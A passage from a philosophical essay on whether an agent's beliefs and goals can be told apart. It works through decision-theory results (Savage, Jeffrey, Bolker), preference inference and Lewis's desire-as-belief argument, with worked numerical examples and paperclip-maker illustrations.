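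The philosophers' examples are weaker evidence if other people don't share their judgments. David Rose, Edouard Machery, Stephen Stich and many colleagues tested this in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), giving versions of the bank story to several thousand people in more than a dozen countries. Raising the stakes made little or no difference to whether participants said the character knew the bank would be open. However, Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou reported in *Much at Stake in Knowledge* (2021) that people are more willing to take back an earlier claim to know something once they learn that the stakes are high.

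Even if Stanley is right that Hannah's goals partly determine whether her belief counts as knowledge, her goals should not affect how likely she thinks it is that the bank will be open.

### Selecting questions and biasing answers

To test whether a goal biases an agent's answers, we can change the goal while keeping the question and the evidence fixed, and see whether the agent's credence changes. Hannah's credence shouldn't change, although she may stop treating the matter as settled. If dreading the queue made her more confident that the bank would be open, she would be treating her goal as evidence.

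An agent that updates correctly on the answers cannot expect to move its credence in a preferred direction by choosing its questions carefully. Suppose the shipowner in Clifford's story has a credence of 0.8 that his ship is sound. An inspector would report rot in 90 per cent of unsound ships and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of sound ones, so the owner should assign a report of rot a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Such a report would lower his credence to about 0.31, and a clean report would raise it to about 0.97. The average of these, weighted by the probability he assigns to each report, is exactly 0.8, his original credence.

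This is true of any inspection, as long as he conditionalizes on everything he learns, including how he came to learn it. He can avoid the risk of bad news by refusing an inspection, but he can't expect any choice of questions to make him more confident unless he breaks a norm of evidence, for example by forgetting the bad reports and remembering the good ones. A careful agent can therefore protect a false belief by choosing its questions, but it can't reliably give itself one that way.

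Goals that select questions therefore don't undermine the distinctness claim, since the parcel robot's beliefs about the bridge are still beliefs. They are a bigger problem for the uniqueness claim. If a robot cares only about reaching the hill, the true model and the no-lake model may both fit everything it is disposed to do, in which case its dispositions don't determine which model it believes. A wider range of goals reduces this problem.

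Evidence thresholds somewhat weaken the claim that an agent's beliefs are distinct from its goals, because whether the agent accepts a hypothesis depends on both its credence and how bad a mistake would be for its goals. If an agent's beliefs are the hypotheses it accepts, they are partly the product of its goals. We can keep the distinction by saying that the agent's real beliefs are its credences, but that is harder to say of an agent that has rounded its credences and kept no record of the original values.

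Only biased answers threaten the independence claim directly, and few goals require them. A paperclip-maker that overestimated its stock of wire because it wanted more wire would make fewer paperclips. The machine whose only goal is to remain certain that it will never rain is an exception. It could try to protect its goal without breaking any norm of evidence by never looking at a barometer. But the goal would then last only as long as the machine avoided learning about the weather, which is not the stability the independence claim requires.

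## Whether behaviour fixes one division into beliefs and goals

Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's world model from its choices because they knew which goal it was pursuing. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the model has to infer both from the same choices. If the uniqueness claim is true, there is only one correct way to do this. A famous theorem once seemed to prove this claim for any agent whose choices are consistent.

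### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. An act, in his framework, assigns a consequence to each state the world might be in. Taking an umbrella, for example, assigns "dry but encumbered" to both wet and dry weather. The theorem also seems to determine the agent's credences and utilities. Only one set of credences fits the preferences, and the utilities can differ only in their zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

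Suppose we offer someone a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if it doesn't. If they don't mind which they get, we conclude that their credence in rain is 0.5. This assumes that £10 would be worth as much to them in wet weather as in dry. But if their roof leaks, money might be worth twice as much to them if it rained. With a credence of 0.5, they would then value the first offer twice as much as the second, and we would wrongly conclude that their credence in rain was 2/3.

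Savage's axioms exclude some cases of this kind. Someone who prefers ice cream to soup if it is sunny, and soup to ice cream if it rains, violates one of them. But the leaking roof makes every sum of money twice as valuable in the rain and leaves the order of the sums unchanged, so the axioms don't exclude it. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the general problem. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s and u(x) the utility of consequence x, and choose any other credences q(s), provided that p and q are both above zero in every state. Then

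p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x).

We can therefore replace the probabilities p with q if we also multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). Every act keeps the same expected utility, so the two descriptions predict the same choices. Savage's theorem picks out p only if we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, and no choice between acts could test that assumption.

*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) points out that we could give every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms the same credences, spread evenly over the states, and attribute all their differences to what they want. Choices don't even reveal which states an agent considers impossible. If it is indifferent to what it would receive in some state, it may give that state zero credence, or it may just not care what happens there. On this evidence, an agent's utilities are easier to recover from its choices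 than its credences are, since replacing a credence p(s) with q(s) rescales the utilities in state s by p(s)/q(s) but can't change their order.

### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example of the problem in 1990. An agent doesn't know which of three states is the real one. A dollar is worth 100 yen in one state, 125 in another and 150 in the third. The agent is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays $1 in a different state, and values any ticket in proportion to its payout. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state will conclude that the agent has a credence of 1/3 in each state.

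Another observer offers the same agent tickets that pay ¥300. That amount is worth $3 in the first state, $2.40 in the second and $2 in the third, so the agent values the tickets in the ratio 3 to 2.4 to 2. If a yen is worth the same to the agent in every state, its credences must be in that ratio too.

| Yen to the dollar | ¥300 in dollars | Credence if dollars have constant value | Credence if yen have constant value |
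|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 1/3 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 2.40 | 1/3 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1/3 | 0.2703 |

Neither observer will see a choice that conflicts with their description. The observer who counts in yen explains the agent's indifference between the dollar tickets by saying that a dollar is worth more in the states the agent thinks less likely.

Checking what the money buys in each state doesn't settle the matter. Even if a loaf of bread costs $2 in all three states, the dollar may not be the stable currency, because the agent might be hungrier in one state and value a loaf more there. However many goods we check, we eventually have to assume that the agent values something equally in every state.

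Baccelli shows that the problem is sometimes solvable when an agent can influence which state comes about. Suppose a manager who gets a bonus for high profits works to make them more likely. The manager's credences then vary with the bonus on offer, and an adjustment to the utilities that hides the true credences under one contract will generally fail to hide them under another. Solving the problem this way requires that the credences vary in enough different ways and that the utilities don't depend on the contract. The second condition is hard to meet, because some ways of raising profits are more tiring than others.

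### Jeffrey's theory

Savage's framework requires an agent to have preferences about some strange acts. For example, the agent may have to imagine a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather (Broome 1990, *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*). Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids this by attaching both credences and values to propositions. A proposition's value is roughly how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true.

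One of Broome's examples is a refreshing swim with friends, which might give the swimmer cramp. Suppose a swim is worth 10 without cramp and –40 with it, and the probability of cramp is 0.02. The value of the swim is then 0.98 × 10 – 0.02 × 40 = 9. The value of swimming with cramp depends in turn on the probability of drowning, and so on. In this theory, we never reach a prize whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

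Ethan Bolker worked out how far an agent's preferences determine its credences and values in Jeffrey's theory, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, interpreted the result for philosophers. If credences P and values V fit the preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X) · (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

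- ad – bc is greater than 0, which keeps the ranking of propositions the same.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true, so that its new credence is still 1.
- cV(X) + d is greater than 0 for every proposition X that the agent considers possible, so that no credence becomes zero or negative.

If c is 0, the transformation changes only the zero and unit of the values. Otherwise it changes the credences too. The new credences still satisfy the rules of probability because P′(X) is c times P(X)V(X) plus d times P(X). Both terms are additive over propositions that can't be true together, so P′ is too.

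Suppose someone is waiting to hear about a job. They think they are as likely to get it as not, and they value getting it at 0.8 and not getting it at –0.8. The interviewer smiles at 80 per cent of successful candidates and 20 per cent of unsuccessful ones. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the transformation has these results:

| Proposition | Credence | Value | New credence | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
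| They got the job | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.571 |
| The interviewer smiled | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.387 |
| They got it or they didn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The interviewer didn't smile | 0.5 | –0.48 | 0.38 | –0.632 |
| They didn't get the job | 0.5 | –0.8 | 0.3 | –1.333 |

The order of the values is the same in both descriptions. We can describe the candidate as unsure of the outcome and equally moved by good and bad news, or as fairly confident and much more upset by rejection than pleased by success. If these two results are the best and worst possible, c can be anything between –1.25 and 1.25, so we could give the candidate any credence in getting the job strictly between 0 and 1.

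The range of credences that fit narrows when more extreme outcomes are possible. Suppose the candidate also has equal, tiny credences in a triumph worth 8 and a disaster worth –8. Then c must be between –0.125 and 0.125, so the credence in getting the job must be between about 0.45 and 0.55. If the values have no limit in either direction, c must be 0 and only one set of credences fits.

So Jeffrey's theory does pick out unique credences for some agents, but it is hard to tell which. Broome finds it unclear what someone's preferences must be like for their values to be unlimited in both directions, and warns that an unlimited scale needn't mean that anything is extremely desirable. If a paperclip-maker valued every extra paperclip equally, its values would have no upper limit, but it could do no worse than making none, so several sets of credences would still fit. *Subjective naturalism in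 decision theory* mentions that uniqueness can also be restored by starting with both the agent's preferences and its judgements about which propositions are more likely. This is sensible, but it treats the agent's beliefs as part of the data instead of deriving them from its choices.

### Two uses of the ambiguity

The AI researcher Abram Demski, building on ideas from Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant, represents Jeffrey's theory geometrically. Demski draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal length is its credence and whose height is its credence times its value, so the arrow's slope equals the proposition's value. Combining two incompatible propositions means adding their arrows. Rotating all the arrows by a small angle changes the credences and values but not how the propositions rank by value.

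In Demski's example, an agent stands at a fork in the road. In one possible world, the left path leads to a wonderful city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth –1. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp, worth –0.5, and the right path to a pleasant village, worth 0.5. The agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely whichever path it takes, so going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth –0.25. Applying Bolker's formulas with a = 1, b = 0, c = –0.5 and d = 1 changes these values to 0.29 and –0.22, so going left is still better. But the agent now seems to think that if it goes left, the probability of reaching the swamp is 71 per cent, up from 50 per cent. Its choice has become evidence about where the paths lead, though its behaviour hasn't changed.

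Demski draws the practical lesson that an agent can have an expected value for everything it considers without having an underlying utility function. This seems right about what Jeffrey's theory requires. Each description of the agent still includes both beliefs and values, so the lesson doesn't imply that they are the same thing.

Jessica Taylor uses a simpler exchange between credences and utilities to argue for the obliqueness thesis. In the umbrella example, the walker's credence in rain is 0.6. The walker values taking the umbrella at 5 in any weather, and leaving it behind at 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. We double the weight on rain and rescale, which gives credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in dry weather, and then halve all the utilities in rain. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.125, and leaving it has 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the walker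 still takes it. But being dry and encumbered is now worth 2.5 in rain and 5 in dry weather, so Taylor's exchange works only if the same outcome can have different utilities in different states. Anyone who rules that out, as Savage did, can reject the new description.

Taylor argues that an agent's beliefs plainly depend on its intelligence, so if we can redescribe beliefs as values, its values probably depend on its intelligence too. Taylor considers this weaker than another argument for obliqueness, and anticipates the objection that some part of an agent's beliefs might be as independent of intelligence as its goals are. We can assess that objection by seeing what happens to the two descriptions when the agent learns something.

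### Why learning doesn't settle it

The walker now sees that the barometer is rising. In the original description, this lowers the credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.25. In the new one, the remaining possibilities are rain, whose weight doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and dry weather, whose weight stays at 0.3. Conditionalization therefore gives a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather.

| | Credence in rain | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella | Choice |
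|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, before reading | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | Take |
| New description, before reading | 0.75 | 3.125 | 2.5 | Take |
| Original description, after reading | 0.25 | 5 | 7.5 | Leave |
| New description, after reading | 0.4 | 4 | 6 | Leave |

The two descriptions agree before and after the evidence, and they would agree after any further evidence. Conditionalization excludes the same possibilities in both and leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the others unchanged, so the same adjustment to the utilities still makes the descriptions equivalent. This is also true of Bolker's transformation. If the interviewer smiles, the candidate's credence in getting the job rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in one description and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the other, but the order of the values is still the same in both.

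This weakens Taylor's argument, at least for agents that conditionalize. In both descriptions, learning changes the credences but not the utilities. The descriptions differ in the prior and the utility function, both of which the walker had before looking at the barometer. To show that intelligence affects values, Taylor needs a reason to think that becoming more intelligent changes an agent's prior, not just the credences it reaches by updating. The example of logical induction may provide one, since a reasoner that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its assumptions can't simply conditionalize.

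If learning can't settle which description is right, a norm about priors might. Suppose the walker knows that it rains on 60 per cent of mornings like this one, and has no other evidence about the weather. Reasonable credences match known frequencies, so the walker's credence in rain should be 0.6. That rules out the description on which the credence is 0.75 and the utilities depend on the weather. In Demski's example, the agent has no reason to think that its choice of path is evidence about where the paths lead, so we can reject the description on which it treats the choice as evidence. In both cases an epistemic norm helps us separate beliefs from goals, even though such a norm earlier seemed to blur the distinction.

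A norm about goals could also single out one division. We could require that being dry and encumbered has the same value in any weather, which is in effect what Savage did. But people agree much more about how to respond to known frequencies than about what an agent should want, so epistemic norms are the better way to choose between divisions.

Epistemic norms support the uniqueness claim only to the extent that they are precise. If any prior credence in rain between 0.5 and 0.7 is reasonable, a range of utilities will also fit the agent's behaviour. For a question without known frequencies, such as whether a valley that nobody can visit is wet, the range may be very wide. And if a prior measures how much an agent cares about each possible world, as Dai suggests, it is hard to see what would make one prior more reasonable than another.

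A norm also gives us the right description only if the agent follows it. An anxious walker might see the same records and still have a credence of 0.75 in rain. If we assumed that this walker was reasonable, we would get their credence wrong, and therefore their utilities too.

### Agents that make mistakes

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann consider an observer who sees everything an agent does and wants to divide this behaviour into a goal and a planner, meaning the way the agent turns a goal into actions. Suppose a walker leaves the umbrella at home every day and often gets soaked. The walker may love getting soaked and plan perfectly, hate it and always choose the worst way to stay dry, or not care and act from habit. All three explanations fit the behaviour exactly.

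Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve this problem. Any record of behaviour can be explained very simply by saying that the agent wanted to do whatever it did and planned perfectly. A more sensible explanation has to describe both the agent's real goals and its particular mistakes. This takes more information than describing the behaviour alone, so the sensible explanation will usually be more complicated than the first one.

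An observer can't choose the sensible explanation from behaviour alone. They also have to assume something about the agent, such as that people usually try to avoid getting soaked or mostly believe what their evidence supports. Epistemic norms are useful here, but we can't apply them strictly. The roulette player who bets on black after ten reds has a false belief about the wheel. An observer who assumed that the player reasoned perfectly would have to conclude instead that the player especially liked betting on black after a run of reds.

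### When the goal is known

An agent's beliefs are much easier to infer from its behaviour if we know its goal. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that if an agent performs well under enough different conditions, we can recover a causal model from its behaviour and its utility function. Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure the patient. Which treatment works depends on a hidden condition, and we can vary how common it is.

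Suppose, in a simplified version, that the agent knows one drug cures 30 per cent of all patients. A second drug works only in patients with a certain gene. As the gene becomes more common, the agent switches to the second drug once half of the patients have it. The two drugs must seem equally good to the agent at that point, so it must think that the second drug cures 60 per cent of patients with the gene.

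That inference depends on knowing that the agent values all cures equally. An agent that valued a cure by the second drug twice as much as one by the first, perhaps because the second leaves no scar, would switch at the same point if it thought the second drug cured only 30 per cent of patients with the gene. We can't tell from this switch alone which combination of beliefs and values the agent has.

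Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this procedure for many changes to the environment, including changes that hide some of the agent's observations. The proof assumes that the agent knows which change is in force and that its decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. If the agent always does as well as possible, then, apart from rare coincidences, its choices determine the exact causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If it does slightly worse, its choices determine a model that is only slightly wrong.

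Performing well under such changes requires more than a fixed habit. Levine imagines a thermostat whose output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room even colder. An agent that kept the room warm after such changes would have to take account of what each machine does.

The theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model that its behaviour reveals, and neither does the later result about agents with many goals. Levine reports that without further assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to recover both the goal and the model from behaviour.

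### Goals written as probabilities

Active inference, an approach from neuroscience, seems to remove the division by writing an agent's goal as a probability distribution over what it will observe. A creature that needs to stay warm might have a goal distribution that assigns 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold. The surprise of an observation is minus the natural logarithm of its probability under this distribution, which is about 0.11 for warmth and 2.30 for cold. Suppose the creature predicts that it will be warm with probability 0.95 if it puts on a coat and 0.3 if it doesn't. Its expected surprise is about 0.22 with the coat and 1.64 without it, so it puts on the coat.

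The arithmetic is the same as maximising expected utility, with the logarithm of each goal probability as the utility. Levine points out that any bounded utility function over observations can take this form, apart from an added constant. Active inference also scores an action higher for the information it is likely to provide. An active inference agent therefore seeks information directly, whereas an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility seeks it only when it helps the agent choose better, unless information is one of its goals. This makes a norm of inquiry part of what the active inference agent is trying to do.

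The notation makes a goal look like a belief, but the agent still needs one distribution for what it expects to observe and another for what it works to bring about. When the creature feels cold, it should change its expectations about its present temperature, but not its goal distribution. Supporters of active inference also use the separate goal distribution, along with the value given to gaining information, to explain why a creature that minimises surprise wouldn't just sit in a dark room. So the distinctness claim still holds in the new notation, and the two directions of fit are unchanged.

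### Beliefs as causes of behaviour

All these results about ambiguity concern what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. They count against the uniqueness claim only if the agent's beliefs are only a summary of its choices. Savage's followers in economics often treated beliefs this way. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard even a preference as a judgement that explains an agent's choices, rather than a disposition to make them.

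Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, defends a similar view, that credences are real psychological states that help cause preferences. On this view, two descriptions of an agent can predict the same choices even if only one is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest a reason to believe in such states, which is that they best explain the pattern of an agent's preferences.

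Someone who thinks credences are real still has to tell a false description of them from a true one that uses unfamiliar notation. Multiplying all of an agent's credences by 10 changes nothing important, just as measuring a table in inches doesn't change its length. Elliott argues that more drastic changes can also be harmless. For example, we could replace each credence c with 10^c if we rewrote the rule for choosing acts to match.

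Elliott argues, however, that the exchanges in Savage's framework describe a different psychology that happens to produce the same choices. In ordinary expected utility theory, any credences can go with any utilities, so a faithful translation should convert each separately. But when we replaced the walker's credence of 0.6 with 0.75, we had to adjust the utility of the same outcome by a different factor in each state, and those factors depended on both the old and the new credences.

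We could detect such a difference in a machine that stores its credences and utilities separately. Suppose one machine has the walker's original credences and utilities, and a second has those from Taylor's exchange. They make the same choices about umbrellas. Now we replace both machines' utilities with the goal of having as much money as possible, where each pound is worth the same in any weather. The first machine will pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and the second will pay up to 75p. So if an agent's dispositions include what it would do with a different goal, we can use them to tell which description was correct.

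This test requires an agent whose goal we can replace without changing anything else. In a person or a neural network, we may not be able to identify a separate part that stores the goal, though researchers can look inside AI models for states that function as beliefs or values. Credences could also be real without every agent having a single precise set of them. An agent's internal states might fit two descriptions of its beliefs and goals equally well, or fit neither.

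E. T. Jaynes separated beliefs from goals in another way, by explaining probability without mentioning preferences. According to *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Jaynes saw probability theory as an extension of logic to claims we aren't certain of. He used a theorem by Richard Cox to argue that it is the only acceptable extension. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion from four simpler requirements, each of which preserves a property of ordinary logic.

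These arguments explain what credences are and how they should fit together without relying on what an agent wants. They don't by themselves determine which credences an agent has, so an observer who accepts them could still be unable to choose between 0.6 and 0.75 for the walker. Van Horn also derives specific numbers, by recovering the classical definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones. If we assumed the walker started from those numbers, we could work out the walker's utilities too. But the answer would depend on how we counted the cases, as it did for Pettigrew's godson and the three candidates, so the same choices could lead us to different conclusions about how much the walker minds getting wet.

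## Whether a goal could be a belief about what is good

A goal might itself be a belief. The umbrella walker's desire to stay dry, for example, might just be the belief that staying dry would be good. If so, the claim that beliefs and goals are distinct would be false, and epistemic norms would apply directly to goals. If there are also facts about value, a machine that kept wanting paperclips for their own sake despite strong evidence that they were worthless would be reasoning badly, much as the counter-inductivist does.

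### Beliefs that seem to move us

In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), Lewis imagines that your department is choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good, so a belief seems to have outweighed a desire. Lewis sides with Hume and replies that you also have a cold desire to hire the best candidate, even though the prospect gives you no pleasure.

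The reply is hard to refute, because we can always credit people with a cold desire to do whatever they do. But it's unclear what this cold desire is, if not the belief that hiring Meane would be good. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, "besire" theorists hold that some beliefs, especially moral ones, can motivate us by themselves and so have both directions of fit. Michael Smith objected that no state could have both, since it would have to both yield and persist when the facts contradicted it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare answer that the two directions concern different things. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong.

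Alex Gregory defends a general version of this idea in *Desire as Belief* (2021). On his view, to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of doing it. He defines desire in terms of reasons rather than goodness partly because of David Velleman's example of Satan, who wants what he considers evil but presumably sees some reason for it. Gregory argues that only desires motivate us and that beliefs about our own reasons can motivate us. Both claims can be true if those beliefs are desires.

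The view also explains why desires respond to evidence. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory imagines offering you a spare plane ticket to China. To work out whether you want it, you think about the sights, the food and the weather. Shah observed that we decide what to believe in much the same way. A Humean can reply that you already wanted good food and have only learned where to find it. Gregory answers that many desires, such as the desire for health, are not clearly final or clearly instrumental, and that reasoning can make them one or the other. He concludes that desires of every kind are open to reasoning. That doesn't seem to follow, because a clearly final goal might still not be open to reasoning.

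Some people seem to believe they have a reason to do something without wanting to do it. Archer, in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, imagines Sam, a psychopath who enjoys torturing animals. A philosophy course makes Sam completely sure that he has a reason to stop, but he has no desire to. Gregory says that a smoker who knows she should quit does want to quit and merely lacks the motivation. This is plausible for the smoker, who finds her own behaviour frustrating, but less plausible for Sam, who doesn't mind his.

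Others seem to have the desire without the belief. The reviewer of *Desire as Belief* in *Mind* describes someone who, after working in the hot sun, feels drawn to a vat of red paint because it looks like a strawberry smoothie. They know it would taste awful and see no reason to drink it. The pull is more like an optical illusion, which persists even when we know it is an illusion. On a rival view, to desire something is for it to appear good in roughly this sense, and McCormack (2023) argues in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* that this view explains better than Gregory's how desires respond to evidence.

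Gregory could say that the worker is only thirsty. He distinguishes feeling hungry from wanting to eat, since someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat. In any case, an agent plans around its final goals and keeps them after reflection. This makes them not much like the worker's attraction to the paint, so Sam is the more worrying example.

### Lewis's equation

Lewis put the idea into the language of decision theory so that he could test it. For every proposition A, let there be a proposition "A is good", and let V(A) be how desirable the agent finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for any rational agent,

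V(A) = P(A is good).

If your credence that a new bridge would be good is 0.7, you want the bridge to degree 0.7. This equality between desire and credence must hold for every rational set of credences, so it must hold both before and after an agent learns something. If it held only sometimes, the match would be a coincidence.

Lewis's first refutation involved some difficult algebra, and he gave a simpler one in *Desire as belief II*, which first appeared in 1996. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, lays out the steps clearly before disputing them:

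1. By the equation, A's desirability is P(A is good).
2. When the agent learns that A is true, it conditionalizes. By the equation, A's desirability is now P(A is good | A), the old credence that A is good given A.
3. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. This assumption is known as Invariance.
4. So P(A is good | A) = P(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" are independent, and they must stay independent whatever the agent learns.
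5. But if the agent learns "A, or A is good", they stop being independent.

The third step relies on Jeffrey's theory, in which A's value is a weighted average of the values of the ways A could come true. The weights are credences given A, so learning A doesn't change them. Lewis argued that learning A doesn't change the values being averaged either, because a complete description of a possible world includes what is good there. He illustrated this with a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly. He valued that world highly because it is very good by its own standards, but he gave it almost no credence.

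To see how the fifth step works, suppose your credence that the council will build a bridge is 0.5, your credence that the bridge is a good idea is also 0.5, and you treat the two as independent. A friend who knows the council well tells you that if the bridge is a bad idea, the council will build it. This means that either the council will build the bridge or the bridge is a good idea, which rules out one of the four possibilities, that the bridge is a bad idea and the council won't build it.

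| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Council builds it, good idea | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Council builds it, bad idea | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Council doesn't build it, good idea | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Council doesn't build it, bad idea | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that it is a good idea** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **The same, given that the council builds it** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After the remark, the equation sets your desire for the bridge at 2/3. If you then learn that the council is building it, your desire should drop to 1/2, but by Invariance it should stay the same.

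Hájek and Pettit point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that gaps between the two credences also refute weaker versions of the equation, in which desire is only close to belief or proportional to it. If both credences had started at 0.1, the remark would have raised your credence that the bridge is a good idea to about 0.53, but your credence that it is a good idea given that the council builds it would have stayed at 0.1. To satisfy all the conditions, you would have to be certain whether the bridge was a good idea whenever you were unsure whether the council would build it, or else stop conditionalizing. Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the equation.

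### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but note that it holds fixed the proposition "A is good" while the agent's credences change. Some theories of value deny that the proposition is fixed. On the subjectivist theory that G. E. Moore described, "the bridge is good" means "I approve of the bridge", so what it takes for the sentence to be true depends on the speaker's attitudes. If the sentence expresses a different proposition after your friend's remark, your credence in the new proposition could still match your desire.

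Lewis considered this reply and found it "too easy". If you want the bridge to degree 0.5, your desire also matches your credence that a fair coin will land heads. If we can choose a different proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right credence, but we have no reason to think it is about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply can be easy and still succeed, and that serious theories choose the proposition in a principled way. For example, some philosophers think the right act is the one whose expected results are best, given the agent's beliefs. What counts as right then changes as the agent learns, even if what counts as a good result does not.

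The subjectivist version makes disagreement hard to explain. If you call the bridge good and your neighbour denies it, you are each reporting your own attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. But even if this explains disagreement, the subjectivist version is a weaker threat to the separation of beliefs from goals. If believing that paperclips are good is only believing that you approve of them, a paperclip-maker would be right to believe it, and its own goal would be the evidence.

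### Believing it good if it happens

Huw Price proposed that the strength of a desire should match a conditional credence:

V(A) = P(A is good | A).

In the bridge example, this credence is 1/2 both before and after the remark. Learning that the council is building the bridge doesn't change it either, since the credence is already conditional on that. The contradiction disappears, but a desire now corresponds to a relation between credences rather than to the agent's credence in any single claim.

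Lewis replied that Price's formula is equivalent to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. He called this "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". As Campbell reconstructs the reply, Lewis's target was the view that beliefs fix a rational agent's desires but that equally well-informed rational agents may still want different things. If G is the same for everyone, rational agents with the same priors and evidence must all want the same things. Lewis did not try to refute this stronger view, although it conflicts with orthogonality much more than the one he did refute.

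Campbell argues that the proof begs the question. If the equation is true, he claims, the credence that a bridge would be good must really be a conditional credence, namely the credence that something good happens given that the council builds the bridge. In that case, the table should not show the remark raising this credence to 2/3. But Lewis argued elsewhere that no systematic rule can take any two propositions and produce a third whose credence always equals the conditional credence of one given the other. Campbell replies that those arguments are controversial.

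Campbell also thinks that G can differ between agents. If so, the formula is compatible with almost any goal. For a machine that wants only to meet its paperclip quota, G is the claim that it meets the quota, and it wants each act to the degree that it expects the act to lead to that outcome. A machine with the same credences could have a different G and want different things. Something besides a machine's credences must therefore determine its G, and whatever does so functions as a goal.

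### Whether news changes what something is worth

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, desirability is the value of news, and news you already know has no value. If you are almost certain to survive the day, learning that you will is worth very little to you. Once you are certain, it is worth no more than learning that 1 = 1.

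Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that this is a dispute about scales. Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely, with values of 1 and –1, and you learn that the better one is actual. We can keep the old scale, so the better world is still worth 1, or reset it so that whatever is certain is worth 0, which makes the other world worth –2. The difference between the worlds is 2 on either scale. Schwarz compares arguing over which scale is correct to arguing over Celsius and Fahrenheit.

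Schwarz seems right about this, and resetting the scale doesn't help Lewis's equation in any case. Suppose whatever you are certain of always has the same desirability, k. If you learn that a lifeboat has rescued your friend, the equation gives you a credence of k that the rescue was good. If you learn instead that your friend drowned, it gives you the same credence that the drowning was good. The only way to avoid this is to let "good" change its meaning as you learn, and Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that it must.

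They also object, without relying on Invariance, that the equation measures how sure we are that something is good rather than how good it is. Suppose two of your friends fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save either one, so the equation makes saving one worth, say, 0.95. Saving both can't be worth more than 1, because no credence is higher than that, though most of us would think it roughly twice as desirable as saving one. If losing both is worth 0, the equation implies that you should prefer saving one friend for certain to a 90 per cent chance of saving both and a 10 per cent chance of losing both.

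This objection also applies to a version of the equation based on causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause rather than by what it would be evidence for. Byrne and Hájek had suggested in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997) that such a version could escape Lewis's proof.

Gregory's view avoids the confusion because he takes the strength of a desire to be the *weight* you believe a reason has. You can be certain that you have a slight reason to buy a scarf. Lewis's theorem therefore doesn't refute Gregory's view as it stands. But Gregory would need to say how strongly you want something when you are unsure of the weight. If he says it is the average of the possible weights, each counted in proportion to your credence in it, he will face another of Lewis's arguments, which extends the proof to many degrees of goodness and again assumes Invariance.

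### Keeping facts and values apart

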